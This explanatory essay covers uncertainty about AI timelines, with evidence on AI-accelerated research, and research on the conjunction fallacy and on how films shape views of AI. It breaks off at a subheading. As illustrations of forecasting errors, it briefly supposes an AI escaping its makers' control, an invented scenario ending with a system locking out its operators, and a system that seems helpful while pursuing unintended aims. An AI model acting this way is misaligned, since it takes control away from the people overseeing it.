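# How to Hold Uncertainty About the Future of AI When Very Strong AI May Arrive Soon

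## What is unknown about where AI is heading?

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will reach a given level of ability and what will follow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, thinks the full automation of remote work is as likely to come after 2045 as before it. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares these two views in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, and cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that the whole debate has shifted towards earlier dates. Before ChatGPT, a "short" forecast meant ten or twenty years, which is roughly what many sceptics now expect.

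A timeline is a person's expectations about when a stated level of AI will arrive. Some forecasters mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually AI that matches people across most mental work. Others mean superintelligence, which would exceed them. Ord prefers transformative AI, by which he means AI capable enough to change civilisation. His rough markers are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong aims, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These need not happen in the same year, and other authors choose different levels, so a date is of little use unless the forecaster states the level. The levels also lack sharp boundaries. In February 2026 an article in *Nature* argued that today's best systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the level a bit higher, but he grants that the matter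 is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see and plan for from the valley even though none of them could name the step at which they walked into it.

### Five questions inside one

People who ask where AI is heading are usually asking several things at once:

1. When does transformative AI arrive?
2. How fast does it improve after that?
3. Who controls it? This could be one company, several, a government, or nobody.
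4. Does it do what its makers intend? Researchers call the work of making sure that it does "alignment", and a system with other aims "misaligned".
5. How do governments and economies respond?

A complete set of answers describes a trajectory, one whole course that AI development could take.

Even if we knew that transformative AI would arrive in 2030, we wouldn't know who would build it, how fast it would then progress, or whether it would do what its makers intend. A single company's system might take over the company's research, leave every rival behind within months and pursue aims that nobody chose, while legislators are still drafting their first bill. Or five companies in two countries might build such systems within the same six months, with progress continuing at its old pace because chip factories take years to build. Those systems might do what their owners ask, and the harm might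 come from mass unemployment. A good answer to one question can also make another more important. If AI reliably does what its makers intend, for example, it matters much more who those makers are.

The answers depend on one another, though. If transformative AI came in 2028, Ord would expect roughly today's situation, with the same American president, leading companies and main technologies. By 2035, he notes, American export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry, a burst bubble may have removed the current leading companies, and double-digit unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulation. The later transformative AI arrives, the less reliable today's list of candidates is as a guide to who will control it.

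Governments have not agreed among themselves or with the companies on how to respond. In September 2026, Amodei called for the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

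### Stating a view in probabilities

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. To answer a question such as "in which year?", a forecaster needs a distribution rather than a single credence. A distribution spreads her credence over all the possible answers so that the parts add up to 100%. In the invented example below, the forecaster is writing at the end of 2026 and has already defined transformative AI.

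| Year of arrival | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% | 28% |
| 2031 | 6% | 34% |
| 2032 | 5% | 39% |
| 2033 | 4% | 43% |
| 2034 | 4% | 47% |
| 2035 | 3% | 50% |
| 2036–2045 | 22% | 72% |
| 2046–2060 | 18% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. (The row for 2036–2045 holds more credence in total, but it covers ten years, at about 2% each.) Her median is 2035, which means she thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. Her 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2060, with 10% of her credence before it and 10% after.

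The median is six years later than the mode because the distribution is skewed to the right. Very strong AI can't arrive earlier than now, but it can arrive very late, so credence is concentrated in the next few years and then declines in a long tail. We can't calculate a mean because the last row includes "never", which can't be averaged with a year.

If an interviewer asks her for a single year, any answer will mislead. If she says 2029, she names a year that she thinks is 90% likely to be wrong, and she puts 80% of her credence on later dates. If she says 2035, people will hear something like "2034 to 2036", which holds only about 9% of her credence. Ord has the same complaint about real forecasts, since almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean between three and five. He also suspects that much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same curve.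 For example, two people could read the table above correctly and still seem to disagree. One warns that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within three years, and the other replies that it is more than twice as likely to come after 2035 as before 2030. The distributions that forecasters publish tend to have this same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts.

### The pace of AI in late 2026

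The early rows of such a table deserve real weight, and two measurements do most of the work in showing why.

The non-profit METR tests what AI systems can do unaided. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's task horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the system will complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success. A three-hour horizon at 50% means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take an expert three hours. It doesn't mean that the system runs for three hours.

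According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the 50% horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April the highest figure was roughly 17 hours, though METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to measure longer horizons.

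METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up since 2024. Globaia, a site that charts other groups' data on AI, reports that a trend line fitted from 2023 onward gives a doubling every 129 days. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about eleven and the second by about fifty. The figures for individual models have held up reasonably well. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, the new horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error. Nobody knows how long a horizon would amount to transformative AI.

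The other measurement is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale. Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-4 scores 122. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the eight-point rise from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 should have taken about seven months, but it took about two. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because Epoch refits the whole scale when it adds models, which can shift scores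 by a few points.

Neither measurement shows what is happening inside the companies. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) as the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI assisting human researchers, who remain in charge. Its estimate supersedes a more cautious one from September, when the safety document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Some forecasters, including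 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody slows down.

Some of the same organisations also report current signs of slower change. Epoch gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that top its index. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In July Epoch launched a test that uses a complex board game to see whether AI gets better at something hard by attempting it repeatedly, and early results suggest that it struggles to improve (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own research, reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in judging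 which goals to pursue.

METR's finding about Anthropic is similarly limited. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up may hold only for well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not for messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look higher than it is. When other companies' models are included, the figure drops to 1.4, according to Globaia. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

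These two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Task horizons and the capabilities index are based mostly on work with a clear right answer, where progress is very fast. The disappointing results come mostly from work that requires learning on the job or deciding what is worth doing. Doubling the world's rate of technological progress presumably takes a good deal of both kinds of work, and no one has a reliable trend line for the second. Arrival within a few years and arrival after 2040 are therefore both credible.

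### Two stories that end the uncertainty

A view like the one in the table is uncomfortable to hold, and people tend to replace it with a single story, either of catastrophe or of normality. In the catastrophe story, strong AI arrives very soon, improves itself within months, escapes its makers' control and destroys or displaces humanity before any government has acted. In the normality story, AI is one more useful technology. It spreads slowly, companies fix its faults as they appear, and economies adjust as they did to electricity or the internet. Either story is a relief, in large part because it answers all five questions at once.

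The catastrophe story draws on real trends and gives frightened people something definite to do. It also gains appeal when people confuse preparing for the worst, which may be sensible even at quite low probabilities, with expecting it. That appeal concerns even some people who are very worried about AI. In November 2026, Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if it came that year. He still thought some readers of METR's report were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He was just as firm that giving it a negligible chance is a clear mistake.

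Everyday experience supports the expectation that things will stay normal. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described how OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because the old ones already answered ordinary questions well enough. That year's large gains were in agents that write software, which most journalists and policymakers never use. Over the same twelve months, the best task horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Each predicted year that passes without transformative AI also seems to support the sceptics, even though the forecaster in the table gave 2027 a 96% chance of passing without it.

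Assuming that things will stay normal is also convenient, because nobody has to change anything. Ord expects that many government ministers who hear that experts can't rule out a late arrival will plan as if a late arrival were certain. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The town still needs an evacuation plan, even though a quiet year is four times as likely as an eruption.

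## Why does a detailed story of the future feel more likely than it is?

Stories of catastrophe and stories of normality both become more persuasive as writers add detail. Names, dates and causes help readers picture the future, but they also make the story less likely to come true, because each detail is usually one more thing that has to happen.

### The arithmetic of a story

For any two claims A and B, the conjunction rule holds:

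P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every future in which A and B both happen is a future in which A happens, and there may be others in which A happens without B. So A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. Multiplication gives the same result. P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the chance of B in the futures where A happens. That chance can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A). This holds whether or not A influences B.

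Suppose a reader gives each step in the invented story below an 80% chance, assuming all the steps before it have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| 1. A company automates most of its own programming in 2027 | 80% |
| 2. Its research then runs several times faster | 64% |
| 3. Its rivals fail to catch up within a year | 51% |
| 4. Most large employers buy its system | 41% |
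| 5. Unemployment among office workers passes 15% | 33% |
| 6. A new government wins power by promising to tax AI | 26% |
| 7. The company moves its data centres abroad | 21% |
| 8. The host country takes a controlling stake | 17% |
| 9. That country's army lets the system run its defences | 13% |
| 10. The system locks its operators out | 11% |

She wouldn't bet against any single step, but by step 4 the story has more likely than not already failed. The chance that all ten steps happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If she were 90% sure of each step, it would be about 35%. For the whole story to have an even chance, she would need to be about 93% sure of each step.

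The 11% is the probability of this exact sequence. A system could also lock out its operators by other routes, so step 10 alone is more likely than 11%, but estimating how much more likely is a separate and harder problem. The normality story also depends on several things all happening. AI has to spread slowly, companies have to fix its faults in time, and economies have to adjust.

### Forecasters, doctors and a bank teller

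People who forecast for a living also break the rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely as one of its parts.

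Students did much the same. In April 1982, half of 245 undergraduates estimated the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

The Istanbul forecasters have a reasonable defence. Each saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. A forecaster who had never considered an invasion of Poland might realise, on reading about it, that it could lead to a diplomatic break, and be right to raise her estimate. But in that case the forecasters who judged the break alone had overlooked that route and set their figure too low. We can't tell from the experiment which group was further from the truth, but it does show that the two averages can't both be right and that the gap between them is large.

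People also make the error when they see both options together, and it is then called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist, and 85% chose the second option.

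Even doctors judging symptoms can rate a more detailed description as more likely than a simpler one. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case notes and asked them to rank each patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which very rarely causes partial paralysis but typically causes shortness of breath. Across the cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

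Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even without a story of how it comes about. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, noted that people who explain how an event could happen come to think it more likely, and tested whether imagining the event would be enough. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine a victory, some for Jimmy Carter and others for Gerald Ford. Imagining a result made it seem more likely, according to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, even though the exercise gave the students no new information about either candidate.

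### The futures nobody wrote down

A vivid story also takes credence away from whatever it leaves out. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their model, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for "support", the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. "Unpacking" a broad description into named parts usually increases its support, even though the event is the same.

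Three outcomes might each have a support of 1 when named. If a judge weighs one of them against "anything else", the other two should have a combined support of 2, but it might be only 1.5 because nobody has named them. She would then give the named outcome a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. If she judges each of the three this way, her probabilities add up to 120%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among physicians. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option an average of 50%. The other half saw the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, though these four options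 covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes:

- 14% was the average for death in hospital.
- 26% was the average for leaving hospital but dying within a year.
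- 55% was the average for living between one and ten years.
- 69% was the average for living more than ten years.

Only one of these outcomes could happen to the patient, yet the averages add up to 164%. When the team instead asked medical students about survival or death in hospital, the only two possibilities, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People inflate the probability of a specific outcome when the alternatives are left vague, but they don't inflate every outcome they are asked about.

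Unpacking can also change decisions. A further 148 medical students read about a woman with fever and headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

Political experts are vulnerable too. In research for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that people who imagine many futures will be less sure of their own forecast. According to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards.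 Considering more possibilities made the experts less accurate, because they also raised their probabilities for events that never took place.

"Foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who don't rely on one big theory, are usually the better forecasters, but they were the worst affected when judging their own specialty. "Hedgehogs", who see everything through a single theory, dismissed the odd scenarios, so their estimates were less distorted. Presumably the foxes knew enough to build a believable path to every outcome and were willing to take each one seriously.

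### How a vivid story passes for a likely one

In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman later described these errors as "attribute substitution". Someone faces a hard question, such as how probable a course of events is, and answers one of several easier questions instead without noticing.

One reason is that its events are easy to imagine. People who use the simulation heuristic run through a scenario in their heads and judge it likely if the events follow easily. Causes do the most to make a scenario easy to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several things that the police might conclude. When one of the options was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding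 the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. But it also gives the reader a reason for the killing, which makes it much easier to picture.

Adding a motive or cause makes a story seem more likely, especially when it is plausible but the reader wouldn't have thought of it herself. In Istanbul, forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption an average probability of 0.22%, and gave the same fall together with a dramatic price rise 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was weaker in this scenario because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

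People also judge probability by resemblance, which Tversky and Kahneman call representativeness. They ask how well an outcome fits the picture they already have. In the Linda problem, the average ranking by probability nearly matched the average ranking by how closely she resembled each type of person, with a correlation of 0.98. Someone who already thinks AI companies are reckless will find every reckless act in a scenario in character, and may count that fit as evidence for the scenario.

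Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first number or story considered. When people judge the chance of an invasion followed by a diplomatic break, they naturally start with how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, which is very likely. They should then lower that figure a lot, because the invasion itself is so unlikely, but they don't lower it enough. Whole scenarios can act as anchors too. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution report on fictional scenarios about AI in security planning, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that planners who commission one scenario tend to treat it as the starting point for everything else. Even planners who commission several may fix on a favourite.

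The scenarios that nobody commissions then get too little attention. Montgomery and Nelson cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who observed that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios written in 1960 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Kanwisher considered such an attack very unlikely. Planning for it encouraged the government to keep its weapons on hair-trigger alert, which in her view raised the risk of an accidental launch, one of the scenarios that had received too little attention.

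### Are people really making a mistake?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many of these errors come from how researchers phrase the question. He expects much of the conjunction fallacy to disappear if they ask how many out of 100 people fit a description, instead of how probable it is that one person does. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute and sympathizes with Gigerenzer's way of thinking, but much less with his wish to overturn the earlier findings.

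Tversky and Kahneman had reported a version of the frequency effect themselves in 1983, so the two sides disagree mainly about what it means. In a 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky compared judgement to eyesight. A mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, which shows that haze affects our sense of distance, even though people can often measure it accurately in other ways.

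In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, ran experiments together to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Frequency wording removed the error in some versions of the Linda problem but not others, and Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant.

The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King raise a different objection in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They think that people who choose the feminist bank teller are sensibly judging which account is more plausible, and that probability is the wrong tool for most real situations anyway. Tversky and Kahneman had considered a similar idea. In conversation, we often prefer the more informative statement, even if it is less likely to be right. For example, a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more informative than a forecast of 3% to 12%, but the wider range is more likely to be right.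 Perhaps the students thought the researchers wanted the more informative answer.

This explanation doesn't work well for bets. Tversky and Kahneman showed 260 students a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Among the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because its mix of colours looked more like the die. They can't have misread the word "probability", or an "and" joining two events, because the choice involved neither. The doctors hadn't misread their task either, since 60 of the 62 whom the researchers asked had correctly assumed that a patient could have other symptoms besides the one listed.

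The critics are right that the size of the error depends heavily on the wording, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that they designed their problems to produce it. The 85% in the Linda problem is therefore not an estimate of how often people make the error in daily life. But a reader who correctly judges which story about the future of AI is most plausible still makes the same mistake if she then changes her career or supports a law as though that story were the most probable.

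### What helps, and how much

The most encouraging results come from small changes to a question. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of the men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The table gives the share of students whose second estimate was higher than their first.

| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
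|---|---|
| Percentages, as above | 65% |
| Also asked for the percentage of men over 55 | 31% |
| Asked for numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Both changes together | 11% |

The error was harder to reduce in the Linda problem. When students could win $10 by betting on one of the two descriptions, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Courses in statistics helped more, but only when people saw the two descriptions side by side. In that version, only 36% of a group of trained graduate students made the error. When trained people saw just one of the descriptions, among other possibilities, they did no better than anyone else. People usually meet scenarios one at a time, so a reader who knows the conjunction rule still has to make the comparison herself, by writing the story's ending as a separate claim and estimating its probability first.

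She could also picture 100 futures for the ten-step story above and cross out 20 at the first step, then 16 of the remaining 80 at the second, and so on down the table. She would have about 11 left at the end, and she could see how many of the other 89 were crossed out at each step.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of setting one specific possibility against a vague remainder. They inferred this advice from their results but did not test it, and they say that no simple method eliminates the effect. The comparison can still go wrong, as it did for Tetlock's experts, who imagined plenty of alternatives but let each new one add to the total probability instead of reducing the probability of the others.

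Later training addressed that problem directly. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, some forecasters learned to develop scenarios by examining their assumptions, considering best and worst cases, and making sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Others studied probabilistic reasoning. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year, and calls it a rare exception to the generally weak record of training people out of their biases. The scenario course combined several techniques, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of the benefit came from making the probabilities add up to 100%.

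Someone who has just read a gripping account of an AI catastrophe in 2029 could test in an afternoon how much its detail swayed her. She would write three or four rival accounts of about the same length. In one, progress might stall because the money runs out, while in another, several companies might reach the same point together and governments impose rules on all of them. She would then divide 100% among the accounts and compare the catastrophe's share with the probability she would have given it right after reading. A large drop would suggest that much of her first figure came from the detail.

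She also needs a row for everything she hasn't thought of, and she will probably underestimate how likely it is. The doctors who saw the short list of diagnoses gave "none of the above" a probability 19 percentage points lower than their colleagues gave the same possibilities when some of them, including appendicitis, were listed by name.

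## How do films, novels and cautionary tales change what people expect of AI?

The forecasters in Istanbul were judging events that might have happened the following year. Film-makers don't claim to predict events, and their audiences know it. In the *Terminator* films, machines start a nuclear war on 29 August 1997, but viewers didn't prepare for one that day. Still, many of the images people bring to a discussion of AI come from films. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, found that more than half the time when he raised the subject, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He explained what he thought was wrong with this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

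### Why a story can't give odds

A forecaster can assign probabilities to many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero boards an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus (45%) in hand. A whole book like that would be unreadable, so a real novelist settles on the weapon, the ship and the colour of the heroine's earrings, even if she has no idea what any of them would be. People then refer to all these decisions by a short label such as "*The Matrix*" and discuss them as though they were a single claim, ignoring the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than any of its parts.

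Authors also favour exciting stories. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the resulting distortion "good-story bias". He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly died out, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

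Good-story bias limits how much we can learn from a film. Studios would make robot-war films whether such a war was a serious danger or close to impossible, because the films would sell tickets either way. The films' existence therefore can't help us work out which is true. A novelist's scenario is some evidence if she chose it because she thought it likely, as Yudkowsky allows, but readers rarely know why she chose it.

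Yudkowsky thinks people treat a film as a case from history rather than as a prophecy. Someone hears "suppose we build a very smart AI" and asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on another planet. Viewers who have seen three of the Borg, the half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*, expect people with brain implants to be unfeeling, much as they would expect a fourth zebra to resemble the first three, although no one has ever met a Borg. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a fictional man's medical condition.

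Starting from a film also skips most of the work of forecasting. Yudkowsky measures this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. To pick the right forecast out of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, a forecaster needs 98 bits to get down to four candidates and two more to choose among them. A journalist who asks "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" behaves as if somebody had already gathered the first 98. The question also draws attention to who would win a war between people and machines, and away from the many kinds of AI people might build and what they might do beforehand to make it safe.

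Yudkowsky supports these claims with anecdotes and a general appeal to psychology, but he doesn't measure how much any film has changed people's views. He also assumes that even glimpsing a word can strongly affect people's probability estimates. Later experiments with films and messages about AI give that assumption only patchy support.

### Too frightening and too silly

Screenwriters need villains whose motives an audience can follow, so the machines in films tend to hate people or want revenge on them. Screenwriters also need a fight that the heroes can win at the end. Someone who had learned about AI only from films would expect malice, a visible war and a rescue. She might be too frightened of a chatbot that sounds angry. She might also be too calm about a system that seems helpful while it pursues an aim nobody intended, because she expects to see a war first and then be saved.

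Films can also make a danger sound ridiculous. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to press for regulation of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they worry that killer robots and charismatic heroes lead audiences to think of an AI takeover as something from a superhero film. People who dismiss the risk often do so by naming a film. The cryptographer Matthew Green divided people concerned with AI safety into those worried about biased content, which can be addressed, and those "who saw Terminator too many times". When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced research on warnings about extinction, she referred to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on her findings, called the phrase "totally inappropriate".

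A risk's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it. People treat fiction as evidence when they predict that AI will attack us because it did in *The Terminator*, or when they rule out an attack because such things only happen in that film.

Experts as well as the public use fiction to think about AI. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that human history contains very few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so people who need a comparison take one from fiction. He mentions a *Financial Times* essay by the AI commentator Ian Hogarth, which compares the race to build AGI with risky experiments on viruses but also refers to *Jurassic Park*. If Drezner is right, telling people to stop thinking about films won't help much unless they have a better comparison.

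### Do films change opinions?

Researchers have looked for the influence of fiction in the debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots". Good Authority's *The Skynet factor* recounts that when experts met at the United Nations to discuss these weapons, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a picture from *Robocop*. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), has wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

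The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects views on autonomous weapons by surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Their study was published in 2018 and summarised on the site Good Authority. They gave each person a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

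Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just been asked about films, but this held only for the most devoted fans. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few cited science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

Young and Carpenter conclude that public opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons. That seems a fair reading, but their study can't show how years of watching films affect people's views. The researchers controlled the order of the questions and the label, but not which films people had watched, and fans may differ from other people in ways unrelated to films. And if *The Terminator* has influenced nearly everyone in America, including those who have never seen it, comparing Americans with each other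 won't reveal its effect.

A team including the psychologist Markus Appel ran an experiment in which some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was associated with a closer mental link between such robots and themselves. Appel's team see this as a benefit, because science fiction gives meaning to technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. Yudkowsky would presumably object, as he does with the Borg, that the participants got their clearer idea of robots from one that a screenwriter made up.

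Fiction can also change what people think is justified. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, though people commonly assume they do.

### What vivid messages do

Short texts are easier to test than films, and several teams have compared different ways of writing about AI.

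*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes one such study, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The team asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks, both before and after they read one story.

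Every story raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it more than the others did. The difference was small, at 0.06 on the concern scale (p = 0.016). Readers also found the victims' stories more vivid. In a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for almost all of the difference, but Ward and colleagues didn't vary it separately, so its role is less certain than the difference itself. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that described a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports.

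That result doesn't prove that fiction misleads people, because Ward's team measured concern, and nobody knows how much concern would be right. A reader who goes from mild to serious worry may be getting closer to the truth or further from it. The team take no position on whether more concern is good, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too worried about nuclear power. One reader commented on the team's post that concern is a poor target unless people also come to understand something true.

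The same caution applies to nearly all the research on messages about AI. In the experiments on Linda and on the doctors, researchers could identify a mistake because some sets of probabilities are impossible, whatever the facts turn out to be. Becoming more worried about AI doesn't violate the rules of probability, so it doesn't by itself show that someone has made a mistake. To find out whether stories make people less accurate, researchers would have to ask readers and non-readers to forecast events that will be settled within a year or two, then compare their scores.

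#### Wording and content

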